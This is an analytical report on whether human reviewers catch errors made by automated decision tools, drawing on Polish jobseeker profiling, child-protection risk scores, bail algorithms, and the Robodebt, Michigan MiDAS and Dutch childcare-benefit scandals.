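The questionnaire eventually circulated online, and Flaszyńska describes clients who chose their answers to reach profile III so that the office would leave them alone. More resourceful clients aimed for profile II, which offered a wider range of help. Researchers have not established how common any of these practices were. Human influence on the profiles was probably greater than the override rate suggests, but it did not necessarily make them more accurate. A clerk who changes an answer gives no reasons, and nobody can check whether the change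 was fair.

### A quota behind the profiles

The statute required help to be appropriate to each person's needs, and the regulation listed 15 factors to consider without saying how much each should count. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the software divided people according to proportions that the ministry had chosen in advance. At first it was meant to put 20% of the unemployed in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. Clerks had little chance of noticing this choice, which was the most consequential one in the system.

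Part of this gap between law and code arose because the team developed the scoring before the law was finished. They had a first version of the questionnaire and its scoring by January 2013, and had adjusted the formula to the chosen proportions by December. Parliament passed the statute in March 2014, and the minister issued the regulation in May. One person who worked on the questionnaire recalled doing some things "a bit in the dark" because the draft law was secret.

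Ministry officials and invited staff from eight employment offices, rather than programmers, chose the questions and agreed on the initial points through discussion. A statistician joined later, only to improve reliability and produce the required proportions. Some team members openly regarded the algorithm as a way around laws they considered bad but could not get changed.

Some of the answers conflicted with those laws. The software counted willingness to work without a contract as a sign of readiness for the labour market, although the Polish Labour Code requires a written contract. It also counted willingness to move house or work abroad, which the law did not require of unemployed people.

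In 2015 the ministry changed the intended split of the unemployed across the three profiles to 15%, 70% and 15%, without consulting parliament or the public. It estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, "a group of hundreds of thousands of people". By comparison, clerks had changed 0.58% of profiles in the first half-year. Profile I ended up with about 2% of the unemployed instead of 15%.

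The quota also makes it unclear what a correct profile was. If a clerk moved a man from profile III to profile II because he needed training, the change might be a proper correction under the statute but would be a departure from the plan for a ministry trying to ration places. If clerks had overridden every result that did not fit the person's needs, the offices would have had more people eligible for help and no more money to provide it.

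### How profiling ended

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, went to court for access to the scoring rules and won in April 2016. Poland's human rights commissioner then challenged the profiling provisions in the constitutional court. In June 2018 the court ruled unanimously that they breached the constitution, because the government had used a regulation to set out which personal data the offices would use, and only parliament could do that, by statute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out that parliament could have fixed this by moving the list of data into the statute, but the software would still have departed from the law.

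The Supreme Audit Office also found that many people did not understand the questions, which could put them in the wrong profile, and that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and offices stopped assigning profiles on 15 June. Flaszyńska reports that the ministry kept a revised questionnaire in the software as an optional aid for interviews and left the formula for the two scales unchanged. Clerks no longer had to calculate a score, could type answers in their own words, and could offer any form of help to anyone.

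In January 2020 she asked all 340 offices whether they could still identify people who were far from the labour market. All 317 that replied said they could. They had reason to say so, and low unemployment had given them more time for each person. One office had replaced the profiles with its own letter codes: A for the old profile I, B and C for profile II, and D for profile III. Its staff apparently still found it useful to sort people without the restrictions.

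### Profiling in France and Austria

Other countries' experience is hard to compare because sources conflict on whether staff or statistical tools do the profiling. Flaszyńska listed France and Austria among the countries where employment staff relied only on their own assessment. But Allhutter and colleagues published a study of algorithmic profiling in Austria the same year, and Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi published one of statistical profiling in the French employment service in 2024. Delpierre and colleagues called the French tool controversial and described its acceptance as "stealth legitimization".

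Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues cite the Austrian study as an example of the more common design, in which a model estimates the probability that someone will stay out of work for a long time. An agency could test such predictions by following the people whose results clerks had overridden and seeing whether the clerks or the software had been more accurate. Poland could not make this comparison, because nobody can observe a person's "employment potential".

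Even then, the agency would have to account for the effect of the help it gave. If a clerk moves a woman with a poor score into a group that receives training, and she then finds a job, the software may have been wrong about her or the training may have worked. A fairer test would compare people with similar scores who received the same help.

### The caseworker's final say in a Dutch register

Dutch local authorities have begun to publish registers of the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined one municipality's entry for Avola, which caseworkers use when deciding whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules written to match the benefits law and checked by legal experts, so its errors should be easier to trace than those of the Polish scores. The entry stresses that Avola makes no decisions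 automatically and that the caseworker has the final say.

The researchers interviewed municipal staff and held workshops with staff, researchers from the municipal ombudsman and members of civil society organisations, eight people in all. One participant pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, and they might have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing for quality assurance staff to check. The same conditions discouraged overrides in Poland. The study did not include caseworkers, so it cannot show whether they are reluctant to disagree.

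De Troya and colleagues then constructed an example of how the safeguard could fail, based on participants' concerns rather than an observed case. If a government database holds outdated information about an applicant, Avola may apply the law correctly to the wrong facts. A caseworker who thinks the tool simply carries out the law may see no reason to check those facts, and so refuse someone who qualifies.

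The municipality was poorly placed to know how often this happened. The register entry records only that the municipality had assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights. The researchers obtained the assessment itself, which included a question about how the municipality measured errors. The answer was that errors occur but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", though the municipality could not know this without counting them.

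An applicant who complains may not get a different reviewer, because the municipality passes complaints to the caseworker responsible for the case. If it also handles each complaint separately, a faulty rule could affect many people before anyone notices that their complaints have the same cause.

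## Field studies of risk scores in child protection, bail and policing

The Polish employment offices and the Dutch municipality could not tell whether overrides improved decisions, because neither had counted its tool's errors. Child protection agencies and criminal courts don't decide claims, but they record the score, what a person decided after seeing it, and some of what happened next, such as an injury or a missed court date. Researchers can link these records to check whether people were right to override the score.

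Several studies suggest that child protection workers add something the risk score lacks, but most judges who overrode the algorithm in bail decisions did worse than it would have.

### Wrong scores on a child abuse hotline

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports suspected child abuse or neglect, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or take no action ("screen out"). Since August 2016, they have seen a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses the county's records about the family. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the county would place the child in foster care. If the foster care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

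For more than a year some of the scores were wrong, mainly because a fault made database queries return zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with recalculated ones. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores would have been unethical in such a setting, so the fault provided a rare natural experiment.

Staff often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They could not see the correct score, so they must have recognized the danger from the call or the records. Among the reports screened in, investigators accepted for services more than half of those that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

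Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly screened in fewer of the overscored reports only in the highest band, where they screened in 66% of all reports labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those given that label by mistake. This weaker result is more relevant to a benefit claimant with a false fraud flag.

The "correct" score was also only the model's own estimate. Staff who agreed with it may have read the records the model should have used. The study therefore shows that people can catch a data error when they have the right data, but not that they would notice if a model gave too much weight to the wrong factors.

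De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could open the original records, had time to read them, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool showed no explanation or input data. If it had, staff might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the display and stopped looking at the records.

### The racial gap with and without workers

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) used records from the same county to estimate what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They assumed the tool would have screened in every child with a score of 15 or more.

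| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool (January 2015–July 2016) | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone, hypothetical (August 2016–May 2018) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Workers with the tool (August 2016–May 2018) | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Workers roughly halved the gap that the tool would have produced. The fall from 11.3 to 9 points is weaker evidence that the tool helped, because the county introduced it everywhere at once and other policies changed around the same time. Some of the apparent disagreement with the tool also came from the fault, because the researchers used corrected scores that workers had not always seen.

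To find out how the gap had narrowed, the researchers observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in 2021. Most did not describe trying to equalise the rates. They thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services, and Black families in the county were more likely to have one. One family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and its score was 20. The caseworker wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing.

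A smaller racial gap does not necessarily mean that decisions are more accurate. If Black children in the county faced more danger at home, equal rates would leave more of them unprotected. On the outcomes the researchers could measure, 46.5% of workers' decisions were accurate, compared with 51.0% if the tool had decided alone. A decision to screen in counted as accurate if the county removed the child from home within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to screen out counted if neither happened.

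Workers objected to both measures, new reports and removals. A new report may come from a vengeful former partner. One divorced couple had reported each other three times, and none of the allegations had been confirmed. Removals depend partly on the county's own actions, because only the county can remove a child and it is more likely to do so once it is involved. Cheng and colleagues compare scoring workers on removals to judging them on "a game that they are not playing", since workers said they were looking for immediate danger, such as an empty fridge or a drunk carer.

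### A randomised trial with hospital records

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) used hospital records, a measure that neither the tool nor the agency controls, in a trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that used the family's history to estimate the risk of a child being removed from home. The score did not take the new allegation into account, and the teams did not have to follow it.

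Children in households with an available score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100, so this result alone is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers' preferred measure, an index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was significant at that level (*p* = 0.046).

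When the score was available, the teams investigated different families, but not more families overall or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited, and children screened out with the score later came to less harm than those screened out without it. Custody, siblings and recent changes also appeared more often in the meeting notes when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's past, so they could focus more on the new allegation.

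The trial compared people who had a score with people who had none. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score. To estimate that missing result, the researchers took the control group and supposed that the algorithm would have investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Where it agreed with the workers, they used the harm that actually followed. If workers had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have left alone, they assumed, generously to the algorithm, that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. For a child whom workers had left alone but the algorithm would have investigated, they estimated the harm as

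max(*y* − *R*, *H*),

where *y* is the harm recorded, *R* is an assumed benefit from an investigation, and *H* is the lowest possible value, which means no relevant hospital visits. Over the realistic range of *R*, workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

Workers screened out some children with the top score of 20 without seeing the score. Later harm among these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When workers had seen the score and still screened the child out, later harm was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. The group was small (*p* = 0.07), but this suggests that workers who overrode a top score usually had good grounds.

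The evidence on fairness is weaker than it first appeared. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly statistically significant reduction in health disparities, a result the authors have since traced to a software error. The estimated reductions are still large but could be due to chance, and the main analysis of race included only 170 Black children.

### Scores that changed few decisions

Teams in Douglas County, also in Colorado, used a similar score and mostly worked as they had before. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of meetings about 207 reports, some of which were randomly assigned to teams with access to the score. They found two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a caseworker to ask colleagues to look again at a child's cuts,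 which might have come from scratching or from abuse.

These teams discussed each report and reached a view before looking at the score. When the score agreed with their view, they accepted it. When it disagreed, they discounted it, usually by saying that it relied too much on the past or didn't account for the present. They found scores near the middle useless. One caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

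The teams' criticisms of the score were often correct, because it did ignore the new allegation. But they criticised it only when it disagreed with them, and some wrongly believed that it used the parents' criminal records. The Dutch police officers in Selten's experiment also preferred advice that matched their intuition. The teams' transcripts stop at the decision, so they cannot show whether the teams were right to keep to their own judgement.

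The timing of the score may explain part of the difference between the two counties. In the trial run by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before they deliberated, so it could still influence the discussion. In Douglas County, the score came when the discussion was largely over. The counties differed in other ways too, and caseworkers in Douglas County were still new to the tool.

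Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, also found small effects in a large county in the western United States that introduced a score in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access seemed to reduce investigations of low-risk families and to move some others to a less intrusive assessment. It made no clear difference to high-risk families. The effects faded over time even though teams consulted the score more often, which may mean that they had come to check it as a routine step without letting it influence their decisions.

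This study is the weakest of the group. Its abstract describes a comparison of how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived. According to its limitations section, that comparison was impossible because the timestamps were too unreliable to separate morning from afternoon meetings throughout the period. Morning and afternoon teams also received somewhat different cases. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in the Colorado trial and so is not a disinterested judge of such scores.

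The paper describes a dilemma for any agency with a reviewer and a score. A score that staff are free to ignore may change nothing. Making them follow it, for example by presuming that every high-risk case needs an investigation unless the team explains otherwise, gives the score more effect but brings the review closer to a formality.

### Judges who overrode the algorithm

The evidence from bail is much less favorable to human discretion. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and many US courts give the judge a risk score with a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

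Judges often overrode the algorithm, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended for release and releasing 54% of those it recommended for detention, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They had information that the algorithm did not use, including details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health. Unlike the Allegheny hotline staff, most of these judges evidently did not benefit from having extra information.

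The researchers had to deal with a gap in the data, because a court can see whether a released defendant misses a hearing or commits another offence, but nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. If a judge releases only the safest people, their good record doesn't show whether the others needed to be in jail.

The way round this is to compare judges who receive similar defendants because the court assigns cases more or less at random. Some judges release more people than others, so the lenient judges' records contain outcomes for the kind of defendant whom strict judges detain. Take defendants with similar risk scores and suppose the records look like this (the numbers are invented):

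| Share of defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 60% (strict judge) | 18% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% (lenient judge) | 22.5% |
| 100% (estimated by extending the trend) | 24% |

If judges released everyone, about 24 defendants in 100 would commit misconduct. The strict judge released 60 of every 100, and 10.8 of those 60 committed misconduct. The 40 in jail would therefore have accounted for the other 13.2, a rate of 33%. People detained at random would have had an average rate of 24%, so this judge detained riskier people than chance would have.

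With an estimate like this for each level of risk, researchers can work out how much misconduct would have followed if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compare the algorithm with each judge at that judge's own release rate, because otherwise a strict judge would look skilful just for jailing more people. The method depends on judges receiving comparable defendants, and on the trend continuing among defendants whom even lenient judges won't release.

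Pretrial misconduct is a fairer measure of bail judges' decisions than foster care placement is of hotline staff's, because preventing misconduct is close to the judges' legal task. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* contrasts this with sentencing, where judges also have to balance retribution and mercy. It describes bail judges as mostly untrained and deciding on the spot, with limited information and little or no contact with the defendant.

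Angelova and colleagues found that 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average across all judges would hide this group, and a court that banned overrides would lose the benefit of their decisions. But the court would need to measure outcomes to identify these judges.

### When a recommendation offers cover

Judges may also follow an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), which describes research by Albright, explains that when Kentucky added recommendations to its risk predictions, bail decisions changed even where the predictions had not. Albright found that a recommendation for lenient bail raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a mistake has less serious consequences for judges who followed the recommendation, because they can point to it if the defendant offends.

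Judges responded differently to the recommendations. An earlier draft of Albright (2023) reported that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. In Allegheny County, however, discretion narrowed the racial gap, so neither result supports a general rule about how human discretion affects fairness.

Public pressure can have the opposite effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Fear of blame had changed how often they overrode recommendations, but had hardly changed the rate of misconduct, which bail decisions are meant to limit.

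### Police risk scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk of further violence to women who have reported a partner or former partner, and to help decide how much protection to give them. Officers reportedly kept its score in about 95% of cases. This is close to the Polish clerks' rate, and the figure has the same limits as evidence.

As with jobseekers who receive training, a good outcome after a high score may only mean that the help worked. Serious violence against a woman with a low score is clearer evidence that the score, and the officer who kept it, underestimated her risk. Spain overhauled VioGén in 2025, so the 95% figure describes officers' use of the older system.

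### What separates useful overrides from harmful ones

None of these studies varied the conditions of review one at a time, so conclusions about which conditions matter rest largely on comparing fields. As in the experiments, independent evidence seems to matter most. Hotline staff had an allegation that the score ignored, and they could open the records behind the score. A benefits caseworker who can phone an employer about a wage mismatch is in a similar position. A medical director has no independent evidence if the software has already processed the whole medical record and the director has no time to call the patient's doctor, the only other source.

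The bail results show that extra evidence is not enough if people cannot weigh it well. Judges had to predict behaviour, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that statistical models tend to beat people at forecasting. Many claims decisions, however, concern something that is already true or false, such as whether a household's income was below the limit last month. The judges' poor record is therefore a warning mainly about claims work that involves prediction, such as deciding which claimants are likely to commit fraud. It is less relevant to a caseworker who finds a payslip that contradicts the computer. Medical necessity falls between the two because it depends partly on how a patient would do without the treatment.

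Organizations may struggle to keep staff who have experience deciding without the tool. The Allegheny staff had that experience because the tool was new. An insurer that automated its reviews ten years ago will employ many people who have never assessed a claim from scratch, and nobody has shown that they would catch as many errors.

The output also differs. In the Colorado trial, a team saw a number and had to decide for itself, whereas a claims reviewer often sees a completed refusal. Asking reviewers to record a view first, as in Douglas County, should reduce deference, but it may also lead them to dismiss good advice. Showing reviewers a score without a proposed decision, after they have read the claim but before they decide, would be closer to what worked in the trial, though it takes longer than clicking to accept a decision.

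Child protection teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, with several people in the room who could challenge one another. Reviewing every claim this way would cancel much of the saving that leads agencies and insurers to automate, so they would probably have to reserve group review for refusals or the hardest cases.

Overriding the score also took fairly little extra work in Allegheny County. Staff screened out about a third of the "mandatory" reports in De-Arteaga's data, although they needed a supervisor's approval each time. Supervisors already made the final decision on every report, so they only had to record a reason as part of that step. Polish clerks also had to give a reason, but this added work to an interview that lasted about five minutes. A claims office could copy the Allegheny arrangement if a second person already reads each refusal. Otherwise,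 the same rule would discourage overrides.

A wrong decision to investigate a family is almost always rechecked, because an investigator visits and can close the case. The visit can be distressing, but it produces new evidence. A wrong refusal of benefits or treatment usually ends the process unless the claimant appeals, so a claims reviewer who approves the refusal may be the last person to look at it.

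## What public inquiries found in three benefit systems

Between 2013 and 2019, public agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands wrongly told many thousands of people that they owed money or had committed fraud. Some demands went out before anyone had looked at the file, and others went out after staff had looked. Investigators in Australia and the Netherlands later questioned officials and read internal papers, so they could find out what managers had allowed staff to do. An override log does not record this. For Michigan, the best evidence is the state's own recheck of its fraud findings.

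### How Robodebt created debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported pay to the tax office, often as one total for the year. The department had compared the two sets of figures for years, and used to pick about 20,000 files a year in which a large discrepancy made an overpayment likely. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more exact figures.

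Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the department treated the tax figure as enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. According to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the software used income averaging if a recipient did not respond, could not explain the discrepancy or agreed with the employer's total. It divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given.

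Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. The year's total is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to all 26 fortnights. To put a figure on the debt, suppose also that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (These benefit rules are invented.)

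| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | A$175 |
| Alleged overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

The person received the right amount but now appears to owe 13 × A$425, or A$5,525. With the 10% penalty the department added to such debts, the demand comes to A$6,077.50.

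The false debt would disappear if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the software would then have spread the A$26,000 over only the first 13 fortnights. But employers only had to report the financial year. Averaging also does no harm to someone whose pay never varies. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially unlikely to have steady pay throughout the tax year, since it does not coincide with the academic year.

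Officials had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), the human services department found in 2014 that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, so this does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, and the department would average the income of people who did not respond.

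### Taking the compliance officers out

The government planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, compliance officers would have needed about 43 years to complete them. The expected savings therefore depended on moving the process online and involving staff as little as possible.

The department instead asked recipients to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had advised them to keep payslips for six months. Some former employers had gone out of business. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, and told compliance officers to send callers back to the website.

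People who answered truthfully could still be given a debt they didn't owe. The online system showed people their employer's name and an annual total, and some confirmed both because both were correct. Nobody warned them that the department would then average the total. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online scheme.

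The royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during this phase (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). Staff who did handle a case had little power over it. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistle-blower's January 2017 report that the department forbade officers to check the automated result against evidence the recipient or employer had already supplied.

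Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, raised her concerns in early 2016 with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with more senior managers. In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with what Taylor had written. Taylor had warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, according to The Canberra Times. She retired in July 2017.

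Public argument at the time focused on a different figure, the roughly 20% of letters sent between July and December 2016 that had not ended in a debt. Critics called this an error rate, and the department objected that a letter was only a question. Both sides used the wrong measure, because the other 80% included debts calculated by averaging, which were themselves unreliable.

### Tribunals that ruled against the department

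Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and several of its members set debts aside because average income could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. If the department disagreed, it should have referred the rulings for a possible appeal. Instead, it sought other evidence about the person who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

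Appeals gave some claimants a careful review by an independent person who understood the law, but did nothing for those who had not appealed. Few people were in a position to appeal, because the debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, might have stopped the scheme in 2017. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Officials first gave the Ombudsman only a newer, more favourable opinion. When he pressed for earlier advice, they handed it over but falsely said that the process had changed since 2014. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

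The government changed its position only after two more years and two Federal Court cases. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings, and in November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

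### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with power to audit them. It also recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms, give frontline staff a better way to report problems, and tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings. The government accepted 56 recommendations in full or in principle, according to its response (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

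The National Anti-Corruption Commission separately investigated six people referred by the royal commission. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concluded that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled social services department officials while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court.

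The anti-corruption investigators noted that the government had carried out the reforms to budget procedure and to dealings with the Ombudsman. There is less evidence of progress on automation itself. According to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), nothing had come of the proposed framework or audit body, although the Attorney-General's Department had begun consulting on a framework in 2024. The same article describes a newer government system in which a reviewer who disagrees with the result can only order another assessment, which the system again decides. The reviewer therefore cannot correct an error that the software will repeat.

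Terry Carney is a law professor and former tribunal member whose criticisms of averaging helped prompt the department to seek outside legal advice in 2018. In *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms better protect individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

### From mismatch to fraud in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to make fraud findings without human review. The software compared what claimants and their employers had reported and flagged mismatches. Steve Gray, a lawyer for claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that a fraud finding then followed "very quickly and without any human intervention". In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average.

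Fraud requires that the claimant meant to deceive, and a mismatch in wage records cannot establish that. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who had a part-time job while on benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved the amount to get a weekly figure, but the employer reported what she had earned in each week. If she earned, say, $250 one week and $150 the next, she would have reported $200 for each, and both weekly figures would have been wrong even though the total was right.

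A person could have cleared this up with one phone call. Instead, Martin's case lasted a year and a half. She did not learn the details of the accusation until the end, so for most of that time she could not exercise her due process right to contest the evidence. The penalty for fraud was four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment, so someone accused of taking $1,000 too much faced a bill of $5,000 plus interest.

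### What the Michigan error rates can and cannot show

After pressure from federal officials, the agency rechecked its fraud findings, starting with cases the software had decided alone and then moving to about 28,000 in which staff had some part. The Guardian reported the result for the automated cases, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave an interim figure for the cases involving staff.

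| Share of fraud findings that were wrong | Software alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Early figures | 93% of 22,427 | 47.5% of 14,454 |
| Later figures | 85% of 40,195 | About 44% |

The best-known rate of false accusations, 93%, covers only the first 22,427 automated cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633 flagged cases for the whole period, and applying 93% to all of them would overstate the number of false accusations.

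The error rate in the table was about half as high when staff were involved, but this doesn't establish that human review reduced errors, because nobody assigned cases at random to software or staff. Cases may have reached staff because the claimant had replied to the agency or because the evidence was more complicated, and either could make a fraud finding more or less likely to be right. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from interviewing the claimant to entering a missing figure.

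A more basic problem is that the recheck covered only fraud findings. Flagged cases that staff reviewed and dismissed did not become fraud findings, so they are not in the table. The error rate could therefore be 44% whether the reviewers were excellent or useless, as this invented example of two offices shows.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Flags received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags | 930 | 440 |
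| Wrong flags that staff dismissed | 875 | 0 |
| Fraud findings issued | 125 | 1,000 |
| Share of findings that were wrong | 44% | 44% |
| Correction rate | 94% | 0% |

Staff in Office A catch nearly every error, but they receive so many bad flags that they still issue 55 wrong findings alongside 70 right ones. Office B's staff approve every flag they receive, and those flags are more accurate to begin with. To tell which office Michigan resembled, the agency would have had to count the flags that staff dismissed and check whether they were right to dismiss them.

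The agency was also judging its own work. When it reversed a finding, the claimant might have received the correct benefit, or might have been overpaid by mistake without intending to deceive. Because the agency had good reason to defend its original findings, the high reversal rates are strong evidence that many people were wrongly accused, whatever one concludes about the staff.

Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and now has trained staff make them. Claimants sued, and in 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports a $20 million settlement that gives the plaintiffs more than the agency had falsely claimed from them. It also reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused and that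 those affected waited nearly nine years for the money.

### The Dutch risk score

Dutch childcare benefits reimburse between a third and 96% of the cost of registered childcare, depending on family income. The tax authorities pay the benefit in advance and calculate the exact entitlement afterwards, so a family may have to return some of it. In 2013 the authorities introduced a "risk classification model" that scored how likely applications and renewals were to be inaccurate. The model was partly self-learning, meaning it could change how it scored people without a programmer rewriting it.

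Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and that applicants without it received higher scores. If a score was high enough, the authorities suspended the family's payments and a civil servant investigated the file.

The civil servant saw that the model had rated the file as risky but had no access to the information behind the score, and so could not check whether the reason for suspicion was sound. A reviewer who knew that a score reflected a sudden rise in childcare hours could have asked about the hours. Without that knowledge, a reviewer would naturally search the whole file for irregularities, which files often contain. Parents lacked information too, because the authorities asked them for more evidence but often would not tell them what was missing.

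The tax authorities, which employed the reviewers, also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their new detection methods. Amnesty International points out that this gave them a reason to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusation was correct.

### All or nothing

Small irregularities could lead to large debts because of how the authorities calculated repayments. Suppose childcare costs €12,500 a year and a family qualifies for a benefit covering 96% of that, so it receives €12,000 and must pay €500 itself, but it pays only €400. If the authorities based the benefit on the €12,400 the childcare provider actually received, the benefit would be €11,904 and the family would have to repay €96. Instead, they could demand the full €12,000. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same effect.

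The rule hit poorer families hardest, because they had received larger benefits and so had more to repay. Most could not have repaid such a sum at once, but parents accused of deliberate intent or gross negligence lost the right to pay in instalments. The authorities made this accusation by default, without checking what the parent had intended, against anyone already marked as a fraudster who had to repay more than €3,000 in total or had received more than €10,000 in a year. A family with several children in daycare could easily exceed either limit.

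Parents who went to court faced the same rule. For years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld full recovery. In October 2019 it reversed its position and ruled that the law allowed proportionate repayment. Officials and judges had treated full recovery as compulsory, so families had not benefited from the discretion that the authorities had all along.

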